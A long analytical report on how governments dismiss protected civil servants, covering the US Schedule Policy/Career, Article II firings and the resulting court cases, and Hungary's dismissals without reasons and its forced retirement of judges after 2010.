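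The hiring rules are stricter than those in the 2020 order. Agencies must now advertise vacancies and choose on merit, and if a job came from the competitive service, they must keep using competitive procedures to fill it. This brings the schedule closer to the Pendleton Act's original combination of strict hiring and easy dismissal, and partly addresses the fear of a new spoils system. However, Trump's June order, *Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service*, requires merit-based procedures "as may be prescribed by OPM", so a later OPM director could loosen them.

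Agencies may not require employees in the schedule to pledge personal or political loyalty to the president. "There are zero loyalty tests in this," Kupor told reporters in June. But OPM had been asking applicants for federal jobs generally to name a Trump executive order and explain how they would advance it. On September 11, 2026, a federal judge in Massachusetts ruled that the question probably violated the First Amendment and paused its use for jobs at GS-5 and above, according to AFGE (2026), which brought the case. OPM replaced the question and told agencies to ignore earlier answers. Although the question was separate from the schedule, it is a reason to doubt that OPM will strictly enforce the ban on loyalty tests.

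Employees moved into Schedule Policy/Career may lose their union representation. The move does not by itself take them out of a bargaining unit, the group of staff that a union represents, but federal law excludes people who formulate or influence agency policy from such units. Trump told agencies to ask the Federal Labor Relations Authority to decide whether the moved jobs still belong there. An employee whose job leaves the unit also loses any protection against dismissal in the union's contract.

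Trump paired the loss of protections with rewards. He told agencies to create a separate bonus pool for staff in the schedule and told OPM to create a presidential award for them. They can also receive severance pay, unless the agency gives them written notice that it is dismissing them for misconduct or unacceptable performance. Agencies therefore have a financial reason to state such a cause, and the employee cannot contest it before the MSPB.

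### The June 2026 order

Nobody lost protections under the February rule until Trump signed Executive Order 14410 on June 3, 2026. In the order, he justified the transfers by the difficulty of removing poor performers. Along with the familiar surveys of supervisors, he cited a finding that two thirds of senior executives reported that their agencies rarely or never reassign or dismiss underperforming managers. The White House's fact sheet of the same day framed the order differently, as fulfilling Trump's promise to "dismantle the deep state". The Government Accountability Project's *Amended Complaint* (2026) quotes that line as evidence that the administration's real aim is to replace career staff with loyalists.

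The order's 229-page appendix lists over 4,800 positions. Because several employees can share a position, about 8,000 people held them, or about a third of one percent of a workforce of 2.3 million. According to Kupor, 97 percent of the positions are at GS-15 or above, and most of the lower-grade exceptions are at OMB. The government had about 4,000 political appointees when Trump returned to office, so the order roughly tripled the number of policy staff he could dismiss at will.

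Bednar built a dataset from the appendix and found that the 54 agencies listed there had used the schedule very unevenly. The departments of Defense, Homeland Security, Health and Human Services, Treasury and Commerce moved the most positions into it, which roughly reflects their size. The Department of Agriculture moved only 81 positions, though it employs more than 74,000 people. OMB moved 137 positions from a staff of 518.

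Bednar takes the OMB figure to be at least a quarter of the office's workforce. The true share is probably higher, because the 136 positions on OMB's 2020 list covered 415 employees. If the new list covers similar jobs, it could again include most of the office. Russell Vought is again OMB's director. The difference from Agriculture probably reflects both the kind of work each agency does and how much its leaders wanted the new power.

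Many of the job titles contain words such as "supervisory", "manager" and "director", and others refer to policy or budget analysis. Bednar found many lawyers and personnel specialists, as well as jobs in procurement and budgeting. In his view, the listed jobs have more to do with running agencies than with deciding policy. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention moved epidemiologists and physicians, and the appendix does not explain what policy work they do. Not everyone with a listed title was moved. The Justice Department alone has more than 10,000 lawyers, more than the total number of people transferred.

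The administration chose jobs for Schedule Policy/Career by their duties and seniority. It did not have to show that anyone holding them had resisted a policy, so the order works as a precaution against whole groups of officials. Whether it becomes a purge depends on how agencies use it.

OPM had estimated in its rule that about 50,000 positions would move, and Bloomberg Government's *Trump Order Makes It Easier to Fire Agency Staffers At Will* (2026) called the first list more restrained than expected. According to MeriTalk, a senior official told reporters that Trump had chosen to focus on the most senior policy staff. Bednar suspects a legal strategy, which also fits the list. Senior supervisors fit the statute's wording best, so a court is more likely to approve their transfer, and a favorable ruling could then help the administration move jobs with weaker links to policy.

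### What the law allows

The main dispute in the lawsuits is what Congress meant by jobs of a "confidential, policy-determining, policy-making, or policy-advocating character". The Government Accountability Project, a group that represents whistleblowers, argues that the phrase is a term of art for political appointees, as OPM itself held in 2024. It cites President Dwight Eisenhower's creation of Schedule C in 1953 for jobs of "a confidential or policy-determining character". The Civil Service Commission explained at the time that he wanted to separate career jobs from those that should change hands with the administration. The group argues that Congress had the same political jobs in mind when it used similar words in 1978.

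OPM now reads the phrase as a description of duties, and stresses that the statute lets the president or OPM determine which positions fit it. OPM also cites *Leonard v. Douglas*, a 1963 case in which the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the removal of an employee from a policy-making job because his superiors did not think he was suited to advance their policies. In OPM's view, Congress built on that understanding in 1978. But the court decided the case under the old for-cause standard, so it is weak evidence of which jobs Congress later exempted from that standard.

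The same court had held in *Roth v. Brownell* (1954) that the government had to follow the Lloyd-La Follette Act's dismissal procedures to take an employee out of the competitive service, even when it did so by moving the job to the excepted service. OPM answers that in 1978 Congress repealed the language behind that ruling.

Neither side has a decisive argument. No president before 2020 applied the exception to career officials, which is good evidence of how the government understood it, but the plaintiffs have to persuade a court to read into the phrase a limit that Congress did not state. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' reasonable readings of unclear statutes, so OPM's revised reading should carry little weight. CRS considers it uncertain whether that ruling also applies to a president's reading of a statute in an executive order.

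A court could also accept OPM's general reading but doubt that particular jobs qualify. OPM's rule does not define the statutory phrase, and its guidance still covers work as slight as "viewing" or "circulating" unpublished policy proposals.

Another part of the statute lets the president take jobs out of the competitive service only where exceptions are "necessary" and "conditions of good administration" warrant them. In *NTEU v. Horner*, a case brought by the National Treasury Employees Union (NTEU), the Washington appeals court ruled that judges must be able to review such decisions meaningfully. OPM had moved certain jobs into Schedule B, claiming that new competitive examinations for them would cost too much to develop, and the court ruled that OPM had not supported the claim. OPM says the case is irrelevant to the new schedule because this time it has explained its reasons at length.

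The larger difference from *Horner* is that Trump made the transfers himself. The Administrative Procedure Act lets courts strike down agency decisions that are arbitrary or badly explained, but courts have held that the president is not an agency under the act. Under the 2020 order, OPM's director would have approved most transfers, and employees could have challenged those approvals under the act. In the 2026 rule, OPM left the decision to the president and pointed out that the act does not apply to him.

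Plaintiffs can still challenge OPM's rule as arbitrary, and CRS expects that they could also challenge agencies' final decisions carrying out a president's order. The Government Accountability Project says that OPM failed to answer the evidence in the comments and ignored employees who had relied on the 2024 regulation. But plaintiffs challenging Trump's own orders must show that he exceeded his powers. The government has argued that this requires "an unambiguous lack of authority", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's database entry *Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility v. Trump*.

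The due process claim applies the principle of the 1985 *Loudermill* ruling to people who already held their jobs when they were moved into the schedule. The plaintiffs say that on June 3 Trump took away thousands of employees' right not to be dismissed without cause, without first hearing from any of them. Bednar considers the claim plausible. CRS is more cautious, noting that if the orders and the rule are otherwise lawful, it is less clear that the employees still have that right. New hires have a weaker claim because they accept jobs that are at-will from the start.

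The government also has a constitutional argument that doesn't depend on the statute. OPM maintains that Congress has little power to protect "officers" (officials who exercise significant government authority) from removal by the president, and that existing law wrongly protects some of them. *Trump v. Slaughter* probably strengthened that argument. But the argument applies only to officers, and the courts have not decided how many of the 8,000 are officers.

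Congress could end much of the dispute by defining the phrase. The Saving the Civil Service Act, introduced in both chambers, would limit the executive branch's power to reclassify jobs.

### The lawsuits so far

Unions and advocacy groups began suing on the day Trump signed the 2025 order, but no court had ruled on whether the schedule is lawful as of the latest docket entries, from October and November 2026. The cases moved slowly because judges paused them until OPM finished its rule, and two cases then waited for Trump to name the jobs the schedule would cover.

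The case brought by the Government Accountability Project and an association of active and retired federal employees has advanced furthest. The plaintiffs filed their amended complaint in Washington on June 24, 2026, and the government asked Judge Paul Friedman to dismiss it on August 24. Both sides had filed their main arguments on dismissal by November 6. The government opposed the plaintiffs' request to submit statements from seven affected employees under pseudonyms. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Government Accountability Project v. United States Office of Personnel Management* shows no ruling on dismissal by mid-November.

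The National Treasury Employees Union sued on January 20, 2025, in the same court. It filed a new complaint on June 17, 2026, two weeks after Trump's order. On October 7, the government asked Judge Jia Cobb to dismiss the new complaint. That request was still pending in mid-October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *National Treasury Employees Union v. Trump*.

Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility, a group that supports environmental officials, started the third case, in Maryland. AFGE and another union had sued separately in Washington, but that case closed in November 2025, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Federation of Government Employees v. Trump*. In March 2026, the two unions joined the Maryland case in a combined challenge to OPM's rule, as Bloomberg Government's *Unions Re-up Suit Against Trump Rule for Federal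 Worker Firings* (2026) reported. By mid-October, Judge Paula Xinis had not decided whether to accept the combined complaint.

The government has argued first that the plaintiffs cannot sue. In the Maryland case, it said in April 2025 that their claimed harm was speculative because the policy might never affect them. That argument was reasonable while no jobs had moved, but it became much weaker after June 3. In both Washington cases, the government still argues that the court lacks jurisdiction. A ruling on jurisdiction could decide whether anyone gets a timely answer about the schedule's legality, because dismissed employees have no MSPB appeal in which to raise the question.

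Bednar expects that plaintiffs will have a harder time at the Supreme Court than in the lower courts.

### The search for more jobs

In June 2026, officials said they had no plans at that time to add positions. By July, the administration was working with every agency to lengthen the lists of positions, according to three people quoted in NOTUS's *Trump Officials Have Told Agencies to Find More Workers to Make At-Will*. One employee said their agency was told "we have to have more!" Another said OPM and agencies were using AI to search job descriptions for suitable roles. One source expected OPM to send expanded lists to the White House by the end of September. A senior official called the work an internal planning exercise and said a new order was not imminent.

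The State Department had already moved its supervisory foreign affairs officers and other senior staff into Schedule Policy/Career. Government Executive's *State Department expands push to reclassify employees as at-will workers* reports, citing employees, that the department began reviewing GS-13 and GS-14 jobs in August. Personnel officials used a short questionnaire to ask, for example, whether the person in each job drafts documents with policy recommendations, reviews unpublished policy memos, or represents the department to foreign governments.

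Questions like these could cover much of a foreign ministry, since diplomats routinely write recommendations and meet foreign officials. The employees did not know how many "yes" answers would make a job at-will. Managers had also told staff to update their job descriptions to include all their responsibilities, which could produce more "yes" answers. The department declined to comment. The account rests on three unnamed employees, though it fits what NOTUS had heard about other agencies.

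Job advertisements suggest that the schedule may also be spreading through hiring. The Partnership for Public Service's *Undermining independence and eroding transparency* identified 137 federal postings in mid-August that warned applicants they would or might be at-will under the schedule. Some were for entry-level and mid-level jobs, including airport security officers, electronics engineers and a rehabilitation counselor for veterans. Others involved auditing, answering public records requests or supporting administrative law judges, who decide disputes inside agencies and are supposed to be independent of agency leaders.

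Some of those warnings may be precautionary or mistaken, because OPM had recommended standard wording and the word "may" in a posting leaves the job's status open. Even so, screening airline passengers seems unlikely to influence policy. The Partnership found no requirement that agencies report future reclassifications in a standard form, so outsiders may have to track the schedule's growth through sources like these.

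### Dismissals under the schedule

Bednar wrote in June that immediate, unexplained removals would confirm critics' worst fears. Press coverage through August and court dockets through mid-November record no dismissal under the schedule. However, five days after Trump's order, OPM gave agencies a sample notice for such dismissals, with space to cite misconduct or unacceptable performance.

The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that agencies have not used the power. Dismissals of career staff often become public through appeals to the MSPB, and these employees can no longer appeal there. Agencies may also be holding back while judges consider the lawsuits, since a dismissal that looked political would help the plaintiffs.

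The schedule could change how officials behave even if agencies seldom use it. A State Department employee told Government Executive that people in at-will jobs would choose their words more carefully and be less willing to give advice that conflicts with the administration's direction. A senior official replied that competent professionals "have nothing to be afraid of". The employee's comment was a prediction, and it is too early to measure whether officials have become less candid.

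## Firing protected staff without reclassifying them

In February 2025, before Schedule Policy/Career was in place, the administration began firing career officials whose jobs it had not reclassified, including some who still had full statutory protection. Several of the dismissal notices cited only Article II of the Constitution, which sets out the president's powers.

Article II gives the president "the executive Power" and the duty to see that the laws are faithfully executed. The government argues that presidents cannot do this through officials they cannot remove, and that applying a law that protects such officials from dismissal is therefore unconstitutional. The argument covers only "officers", who hold significant government authority. Everyone else in government is an employee. Principal officers, such as cabinet secretaries, need Senate confirmation. Inferior officers work under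 principal officers, and Congress may let department heads appoint them.

A president who moves a job into Schedule Policy/Career is using an exception that Congress wrote into the civil service statutes, and has to name the job in an executive order. An agency can instead invoke Article II to fire one person in a single email, without showing that the job influences policy. Congress could end reclassification by rewriting the exception, but under the government's theory it could not legislate away the Article II power, because it never had the authority to protect these officials.

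### The firing of Maurene Comey

Maurene Comey was a federal prosecutor in Manhattan for almost ten years. Her cases included those of Jeffrey Epstein, Ghislaine Maxwell and Senator Robert Menendez, and she was rated "outstanding" every year from 2019 to 2024, according to *Can the Attorney General Remove Assistant U.S. Attorneys at Will?* (Bednar, 2026). On July 16, 2025, Justice Department officials fired her by email, citing only "Article II of the United States Constitution and the laws of the United States".

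Comey alleges that the department fired her because her father is James Comey, the former FBI director and a longtime opponent of Trump, or because of the political views it assumed she held. If she is right, her father's resistance provoked the dismissal and her own work played no part in it.

Judge Jesse Furman first had to decide whether she could sue in court, because the Civil Service Reform Act of 1978 sends most dismissed employees to the Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB). He ruled that she could. The board hears appeals against dismissals for "such cause as will promote the efficiency of the service", as the SDNY Blog explains, and the department had not claimed any such cause. It had relied on the Constitution alone, which took the case outside the system that Congress built for the board.

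Furman (2026), in *Comey v. United States Department of Justice*, ruled for Maurene Comey on October 26. The government had first cited a statute that makes each assistant US attorney "subject to removal by the Attorney General". Furman accepted that the attorney general has this power, but held that the 1978 act limits the reasons for which it can be used and sets limits on the procedure. The government conceded that it had not respected those limits, according to a passage of the opinion quoted in Mitchell (2026), *YES!!! Court Rules that Firing of Maurene Comey was Illegal!* That left only the constitutional argument, which Furman also rejected.

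Judge Furman ordered retroactive reinstatement and back pay for Maurene Comey up to December 20, 2025, the date he inferred she had taken another job. He also declared that the government had violated the separation of powers and her right to due process. Because he decided the case on the written pleadings, he did not have to find out why the Justice Department fired her. For-cause protection let Comey win without proving retaliation. The department plans to appeal, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ defends Maurene Comey's firing; Judge Furman rules it unlawful* (2026).

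### How far down the removal power reaches

The government's strongest support is *Trump v. Slaughter*, the June 2026 ruling on the Federal Trade Commission. According to the Supreme Court's (2026) summary of the case, Trump had told two commissioners only that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, although the statute required inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance for removal. The majority's reasoning about control of executive power does not obviously stop at the top rank. A prosecutor who decides whom to charge uses executive power at least as plainly as a trade commissioner does. The ABA Journal reported that Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia, called the language "exceptionally broad" and thought it notable that the Court mentioned no exception for civil service protections.

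But according to CRS, the Court did not decide whether the president can directly remove inferior officers. In *Trump v. Cook*, released the same day, the Court upheld the protections of Federal Reserve governors, so the removal power has at least some exceptions.

The main precedent against the government is *United States v. Perkins* (1886). The Navy had discharged a cadet engineer to save money, although the law required a court-martial or failed examination first. The Supreme Court held that when Congress lets a department head appoint an inferior officer, it may also restrict that officer's removal.

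The government reads *Perkins* narrowly. In *Seila Law* (2020), a case about the head of a consumer finance agency, the Supreme Court described the *Perkins* exception as covering inferior officers "with limited duties and no policymaking or administrative authority". That description fits a naval cadet much better than a federal prosecutor. In Comey's case, the government also argued that the power to prosecute belongs to the president alone, calling it "conclusive and preclusive" and relying partly on *Trump v. United States*, the 2024 ruling on presidential immunity.

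The first judge to consider the question after *Slaughter* rejected the government's reading within about a month. The case concerned Mary Comans, the chief financial officer of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), who supervised about 450 people until the government fired her in February 2025. According to *Inferior Officers Protections Post-Slaughter* (Baker, Bednar and Wildermuth, 2026), Judge Michael Nachmanoff asked whether her protections impeded the president's ability to perform his constitutional duty, and answered with "a clear 'no'".

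Furman reached the same result in October. He relied on nearly two centuries of Supreme Court decisions and added that a district judge could not disregard *Perkins* even if later rulings had weakened it. In November, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld another limit on removal. Congress had required an advisory board's approval to fire the director of Voice of America, the government's international broadcaster. Agency leaders had tried to fire him without it. Pillard (2026), in *Abramowitz v. Lake*, wrote for a three-judge panel that the requirement was consistent with Article II. An appeals court's decision carries more weight than a district judge's, but Congress had an unusual reason for this limit, to keep politicians from interfering in a newsroom.

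The courts' answer also has a practical basis, since inferior officers answer to superiors who can overrule them and whom the president can fire. For this reason, Justice Antonin Scalia, a leading defender of presidential power, accepted in 1988 that Congress may protect inferior officers. But supervision does little against hidden obstruction, which is where the power to dismiss without proof helps the government most.

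Lower courts have to follow *Perkins*, but the Supreme Court could narrow or overrule it. If it did, cases would depend on who counts as an officer. Baker and colleagues think Comans probably was one, because FEMA's regulations let her approve certain disaster costs. Her seniority and responsibility for a budget of roughly $45 billion would not have been enough. Their analysis shows that the results could be odd, since two officials with the same title could have different protections if their agencies assign decisions differently.

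### Immigration judges

Immigration judges, who decide whether people may stay in the United States, work for the Justice Department and do not have the lifetime tenure of other federal judges. The Associated Press' *Supreme Court sides with immigration judges in speech case for now* (2025) reports that by December 2025 the administration had fired dozens whom Trump's allies saw as too lenient. If leniency was the reason, the supposed resistance consisted of rulings that the government could read and appeal. The number of immigrants a judge lets stay does not show whether the lenient rulings were wrong or required by law.

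The Justice Department fired two assistant chief immigration judges, Megan Jackler and Brandon Jaroch, on February 14, 2025, without notice and citing only Article II. They appealed to the MSPB, and one of its administrative judges ruled in their favor that August. The board had long refused to rule on the constitutionality of the statute that created it. But the department's Office of Legal Counsel, which issues legal opinions for the executive branch, had concluded that the board must consider constitutional arguments that agencies raise. On March 20, 2026, the board's two members, both Republicans, reversed the administrative judge's decision.

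Baker, Bednar and Wildermuth (2026) describe the Merit Systems Protection Board's reasoning in *MSPB Strikes Down Tenure Protections for Immigration Judges*. The board reasoned that immigration judges are inferior officers because they take evidence, issue subpoenas and decide whether someone can remain in the country. Among inferior officers, Congress can protect only those with limited duties, and these judges exercise independent judgment in a field of "significant consequences", so the dismissal protections cannot apply to them. The board's power to hear their appeals comes from the same protections, so it lost that power too. The board then applied this result to another group of judges in *11 Terminated DOJ Immigration Judges*.

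Baker and colleagues agree with the MSPB that immigration judges are inferior officers but think the rest of its reasoning is wrong. They argue that a rule protecting only officers without real authority protects almost nobody, because an official without such authority would not be an officer at all. They also point out that an appeals board and the attorney general can overturn immigration judges' decisions. The MSPB discounted this review because it is discretionary, but in *United States v. Arthrex* (2021), a case about patent judges, the Supreme Court treated discretionary review by a superior as enough supervision. Both criticisms are persuasive. The MSPB's test could also reach well beyond immigration judges, since tax auditors and drug reviewers work in fields with significant consequences too.

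On June 17, 2026, the full Federal Circuit agreed to hear Jackler and Jaroch's appeal. The court normally sits in panels of three and reserves full hearings for its most important cases. The appellants' lawyers expected argument in the fall, according to Federal News Network's *Fired DOJ immigration judges granted rare full-court appellate hearing* (2026), and the press had reported no decision by early December. The MSPB would have to follow the ruling in other agencies' cases as well as those of immigration judges.

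Until then, employees will have trouble knowing where to take a complaint. When Comans appealed to the MSPB, the government said that the board could not hear an Article II dismissal, but when she went to court, it said that she had to go to the board. Nachmanoff refused to accept the switch. His reasoning, like Furman's, applies only when the government relies on Article II alone, so an agency could probably send future cases back to the board by adding an ordinary ground for dismissal.

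Some employees have tried to reach the courts by arguing that the MSPB is no longer independent enough to do what Congress intended. The board has stopped publicly calling itself "independent", and the administration has moved the lawyers who draft its decisions into Schedule Policy/Career. In June 2025 a federal appeals court took this kind of argument seriously in a case brought by the immigration judges' association. The Supreme Court reversed that decision on May 26, 2026, because no party had raised the argument. Two justices said they would have rejected the argument anyway.

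Tania Nemer's case tests a more extreme version of the government's theory. The department fired her 15 days after Trump's inauguration, while she was on the bench. She was still in her two-year probationary period, so she had fewer rights to contest the firing than Jackler and Jaroch did. But GBH explains that civil rights law and the constitutional protection for political speech still cover probationary employees. Nemer alleges that the department violated Title VII, the federal law against job discrimination, and the First Amendment.

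The Justice Department's equal employment office had dismissed her complaint in September 2025. It held that no statute limited her removal, and that if one did, "the statute would run afoul of Article II", as quoted in JURIST's *Fired US immigration judge claims civil rights violations by Department of Justice* (2025). Raymond reported for Reuters that the office applied this reasoning to Title VII.

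On December 1, 2026, Judge Sparkle Sooknanan rejected that position and ruled that Title VII and the First Amendment still bind the department when it fires an immigration judge (Naham, 2026, *Trump cannot simply fire 'all recently hired female immigration judges nationwide'*). She allowed both claims to proceed to discovery but has not decided whether the department discriminated against Nemer.

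The government's position is weaker here than in Comey's case. A for-cause rule restricts a president's choice of subordinates because the government must show a good reason for every dismissal, whereas Title VII prohibits dismissal for only a few bad reasons. It is hard to see why a president would need the power to discriminate in order to carry out the laws.

Another former immigration judge sued in September 2026, alleging that the department fired her after she raised concerns that immigration agents had unlawfully detained an unaccompanied child (ABC News, *Ex-immigration judge sues Trump administration, alleging she was fired over whistleblowing*, 2026). If she can prove it, her case would be a clear example of someone being fired for objecting candidly.

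### The EPA's public dissenters

Seven former Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) employees, fired over signing an open "declaration of dissent", sued in July 2026 to get their jobs back. They say they signed in their personal capacities and did nothing wrong, and that the agency picked them for removal because they had fewer civil service protections, according to Wagner (2026), in *Fired EPA dissenters sue for reinstatement, alleging First Amendment violations*.

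The EPA signers' claim depends on free speech, not on who counts as an officer. Under *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968), the First Amendment protects public employees who speak as citizens on matters of public concern, unless the harm to their employer's work outweighs their interest in speaking. The Supreme Court held in *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006) that this protection does not cover what employees say as part of their duties, so it matters whether the seven signed in their personal capacities. Comey could win without showing why the department fired her, but the EPA signers have to connect their dismissals to the declaration. The agency can answer that the declaration damaged working relationships or cast doubt on whether the signers would carry out its policies.

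Supporters of a stronger removal power see some basis for such doubts. The Daily Signal's *Supreme Court Deals Massive Blow to the Deep State* cites a poll of federal employees in the Washington area who earned at least $150,000 and had voted for Kamala Harris. Of these, 75 percent said they would disobey a lawful order from Trump if they considered it bad policy. This figure reflects only a narrow group's answers to a hypothetical question. Signing a declaration is also different from disobeying an order, and someone who objects in public may still do the work.

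Open dissent is far easier to punish than covert obstruction. The EPA's signers had identified themselves, whereas the General Services Administration needed an investigation to trace one leaked draft order. The EPA case suggests that public dissent can be enough to get people fired, even if nobody accuses them of blocking a policy. But court cases will overrepresent open dissenters, because employees whose sabotage is never discovered have no dismissal to challenge. The EPA case therefore cannot show that agencies dismiss open dissenters more often than saboteurs.

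If the seven are right about how the agency chose them, the strength of their protections mattered more than anything they had done, and a better-protected colleague could have signed the same text and kept her job. Firing people on that basis would do little to stop covert obstruction, because an official who was quietly undermining a policy would have had good reason not to sign.

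## Hungary after 2010: dismissal without reasons

The Trump administration had to work within statutes that only Congress could change, or argue that the Constitution overrode them. Hungary's government had more freedom after April 2010, when Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, and a small Christian Democratic ally won two thirds of the seats in parliament. They could now rewrite the constitution as well as ordinary laws, and within three months they had changed the rules for dismissing officials.

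### Two months' notice

From July 6, 2010, section 8(1) of a new act let employers dismiss government officials (staff of ministries and other central bodies) on two months' notice without giving a reason. Portfolio's *Constitutional court limits govt rights to sack civil servants* reported that in December parliament extended this power to other civil servants. Unlike Schedule Policy/Career, the Hungarian rule applied regardless of an official's duties. One woman dismissed under it worked for an administrative inspectorate.

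The official reason for the change was that dismissing a civil servant had been practically impossible. Hungary's Constitutional Court later said that the 1992 civil service act had never made officials impossible to dismiss, and that parliament had since added grounds for dismissing them. The Court found another purpose in the new act's explanatory text, the "simpler realisation of government endeavours".

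In February 2011 the Court struck down section 8(1) in decision 8/2011. The ruling was unanimous, according to the Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *Constitutional Court annuls rules on unreasoned dismissal for civil servants*. The judges accepted that parliament could make dismissal easier, and noted that almost every European state was loosening its rules. But they held that parliament had to set the grounds itself and could not give employers an unlimited choice.

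The Court gave three further reasons, which the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of K.M.C. v. Hungary* (2012) quotes at length. First, officials work in a strict hierarchy, so it is unreasonable to expect them to defend their professional and legal views openly when they may lose their jobs for it. Second, the law made it hard to sue, because in most cases officials had to prove that their dismissal was unlawful without knowing the reason for it. Third, treating officials as mere "means" of carrying out state tasks violated their dignity. Defenders of American protections also make the first argument. It is a plausible argument about incentives, but it does not measure how Hungarian officials behaved.

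The Court left section 8(1) in force until May 31, 2011, presumably to give parliament time to replace it, so employers could keep using a rule that the Court had already found unconstitutional. The parallel rule for other civil servants also remained in force for a few more weeks. On March 7 a state body used it to dismiss a financial administrator, according to *Hungary / Kúria / Mfv.I.10.116/2015/6*, a case summary by the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA). The Court annulled that rule in a second decision in the spring, this time with immediate effect.

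### Loss of confidence

Parliament replaced the power with a narrower one. The 2011 act on public service officials allowed superiors to dismiss an official in whom they had lost confidence, but required them to give reasons. The act tied loss of confidence to an official's duty of professional loyalty toward superiors.

Officials could now contest the facts behind a dismissal, which K.M.C. and others had been unable to do. But confidence is partly a superior's state of mind, so a court can't easily disprove a superior's claim to have lost it. The new ground came close to making perceived resistance a lawful reason for dismissal, whether or not the official had obstructed anything. Its effect depended heavily on how much proof the labor courts demanded.

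In 2018 parliament passed a separate act on government administration, which took effect in 2019 and covered ministries and other government offices. It organized staff around posts whose number the government sets, and gave superiors wide discretion over pay within broad bands. A government could therefore end jobs by cutting posts, and superiors could use pay to reward or punish officials without dismissing them.

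### What K.M.C. won

On September 27, 2010, the inspectorate dismissed K.M.C., whom the European court identifies only by her initials. She had until October 26 to sue but did not, because the inspectorate had given no reason that she could contest. Decision 8/2011 came almost four months after that deadline, too late to help her.

The government told the European Court of Human Rights that she should have sued anyway, since her case might later have benefited from the Constitutional Court's rulings. It also argued that a dismissal without reasons could not hurt her reputation, because it implied nothing about her work. The European court held that nobody can bring a meaningful case without knowing the employer's position, and that the right to sue had therefore lost "all substance". In July 2012 it ruled unanimously that Hungary had violated her right of access to a court.

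The court awarded her only €6,000 for non-financial harm and €3,000 for costs. It rejected her claim for €19,590 in financial losses because it saw no causal link between them and the violation. It did not order the inspectorate to take her back, whereas Judge Furman ordered reinstatement and back pay for Maurene Comey. Another former civil servant, A.B., brought the same complaint and settled with the government in 2015, according to a later decision of the European Court of Human Rights.

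These cases prove that employers used the power, but not how often. People who thought a lawsuit was hopeless don't appear in the case law, and K.M.C. does only because she took her case to Strasbourg. Staff turnover figures would not show the number of unexplained dismissals either, because the government merged ministries in 2010 and some officials leave after any change of government.

Dismissal was one of several measures against people on the public payroll. Kartyas (2014) lists K.M.C.'s case alongside disputes over a 98 percent tax on state employees and the early end of the data protection ombudsman's term.

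### Judges over 62

Through 2011, Hungarian judges could work until they were 70. The new constitution, the Fundamental Law of April 2011, lowered the limit to the general retirement age, which was then 62. Judges who had turned 62 by January 1, 2012 had to leave by June 30, and those who turned 62 later that year had to leave by December 31. The change also covered prosecutors and, from 2014, notaries.

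Much better figures exist for judges than for officials. In a joint statement in April 2011, Hungary's senior judges counted 228 colleagues who would be over the age limit at the start of 2012 and 46 more who would reach it during the year, together a tenth of the judiciary. Of the first 228, 121 helped to run courts or supervised other judges, so the change opened a large share of the courts' leadership posts at once. The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Baka v. Hungary* (2016) reproduces these figures.

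The judges were campaigning against the measure, but the figures are based on dates of birth and should be roughly accurate. They are still forecasts, and some of the 274 would have retired in 2012 anyway. EUbusiness's *EU court blasts Hungary over forced retirement of judges* gave a lower figure, about 200 judges, and also called that 10 percent, though 200 would be nearer 7 percent if 274 was a tenth of the judiciary.

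The government said it wanted the same retirement age across the public service and a more balanced age structure that would help young lawyers become judges. The European Commission challenged the law as age discrimination, and the EU's highest court ruled against Hungary on November 6, 2012, in case C-286/12.

In *The radical lowering of the retirement age for Hungarian judges* (2012), the Court of Justice of the European Union accepted both aims as legitimate but found that the law served neither properly. Judges had reasonably expected to work until 70, and they had little time to prepare for a pension at least 30 percent below their salary. Hungary was also cutting their retirement age by eight years at once, while it planned to raise the general retirement age from 62 to 65 gradually over eight years. Young lawyers would benefit unevenly, because eight age groups of judges would leave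 in 2012 and only one in 2013. Openings would become scarcer still as the general retirement age rose, so the law would help one group of applicants at the expense of the next.

The law fit its stated aims poorly, which is a reason to suspect another motive. The judges who signed the joint statement inferred a political one, and said the retirement age was put in the constitution so that the Constitutional Court could not review it. But the EU court decided the case on age discrimination and did not need to determine the government's motive.

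In July 2012, Hungary's Constitutional Court struck down the law lowering judges' retirement age, according to Diritti Comparati's *The final blow to the Hungarian law lowering judges’ retirement age*. The deadline for the first and largest group to retire had already passed on June 30. In 2013 parliament set a new limit of 65, to be phased in over about ten years, and let the retired judges either return or take compensation. Only a minority appear to have returned. Former court presidents could get their leadership posts back only if nobody had filled them, so the government's changes at the top of the courts largely survived. Poland's government later tried to force its own judges to retire.

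### The removal of András Baka

András Baka was a judge at the European Court of Human Rights from 1991 to 2008, and then sat on the Budapest Court of Appeal for more than a year. In June 2009 parliament elected him president of Hungary's Supreme Court for a term due to end in June 2015. He also headed the National Council of Justice, which managed the courts. The law required him, in that role, to comment on bills that affected judges.

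Baka commented often on legislation in 2011. In February his spokesman criticized a bill to annul convictions from the 2006 riots. A Fidesz committee chairman replied that it was "unfortunate" for a judge to try to influence legislation in this way. In April Baka wrote to Orbán that the new retirement age was humiliating and professionally unjustifiable. In August he became the first Supreme Court president to use his power to challenge a law before the Constitutional Court. The law concerned criminal procedure, and he won the case in December. On November 3 he told parliament that its plan for a new judicial office would create an "uncontrollable power" over the courts.

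Until then, the government had said he would stay. A Fidesz politician promised in April that only the court's name would change, to the Kúria. On October 19 the state secretary for justice said the legislation would "certainly not provide any legal ground" for replacing the chief justice. Just over two weeks after Baka's November speech, members of parliament began proposing amendments to end his term. Parliament passed them, and he lost the post on January 1, 2012, three and a half years early.

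Parliament also changed the eligibility rules for Baka's post. Candidates now needed five years' experience as a judge, and Daily News Hungary's *Strasbourg Court Rules Authorities Wrong To Terminate Former Top Judge’s Mandate* reports that the experience had to be in Hungary. Baka was ineligible because he had served less than four years on the Hungarian bench and his time in Strasbourg did not count.

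The government's reason was that the Kúria's president would have different duties from the old court's president. This was partly true, because a new National Judicial Office took over the management of the courts. But the October bill already split the two jobs, and the state secretary said then that Baka would stay, so the split doesn't explain why the government changed its mind in November.

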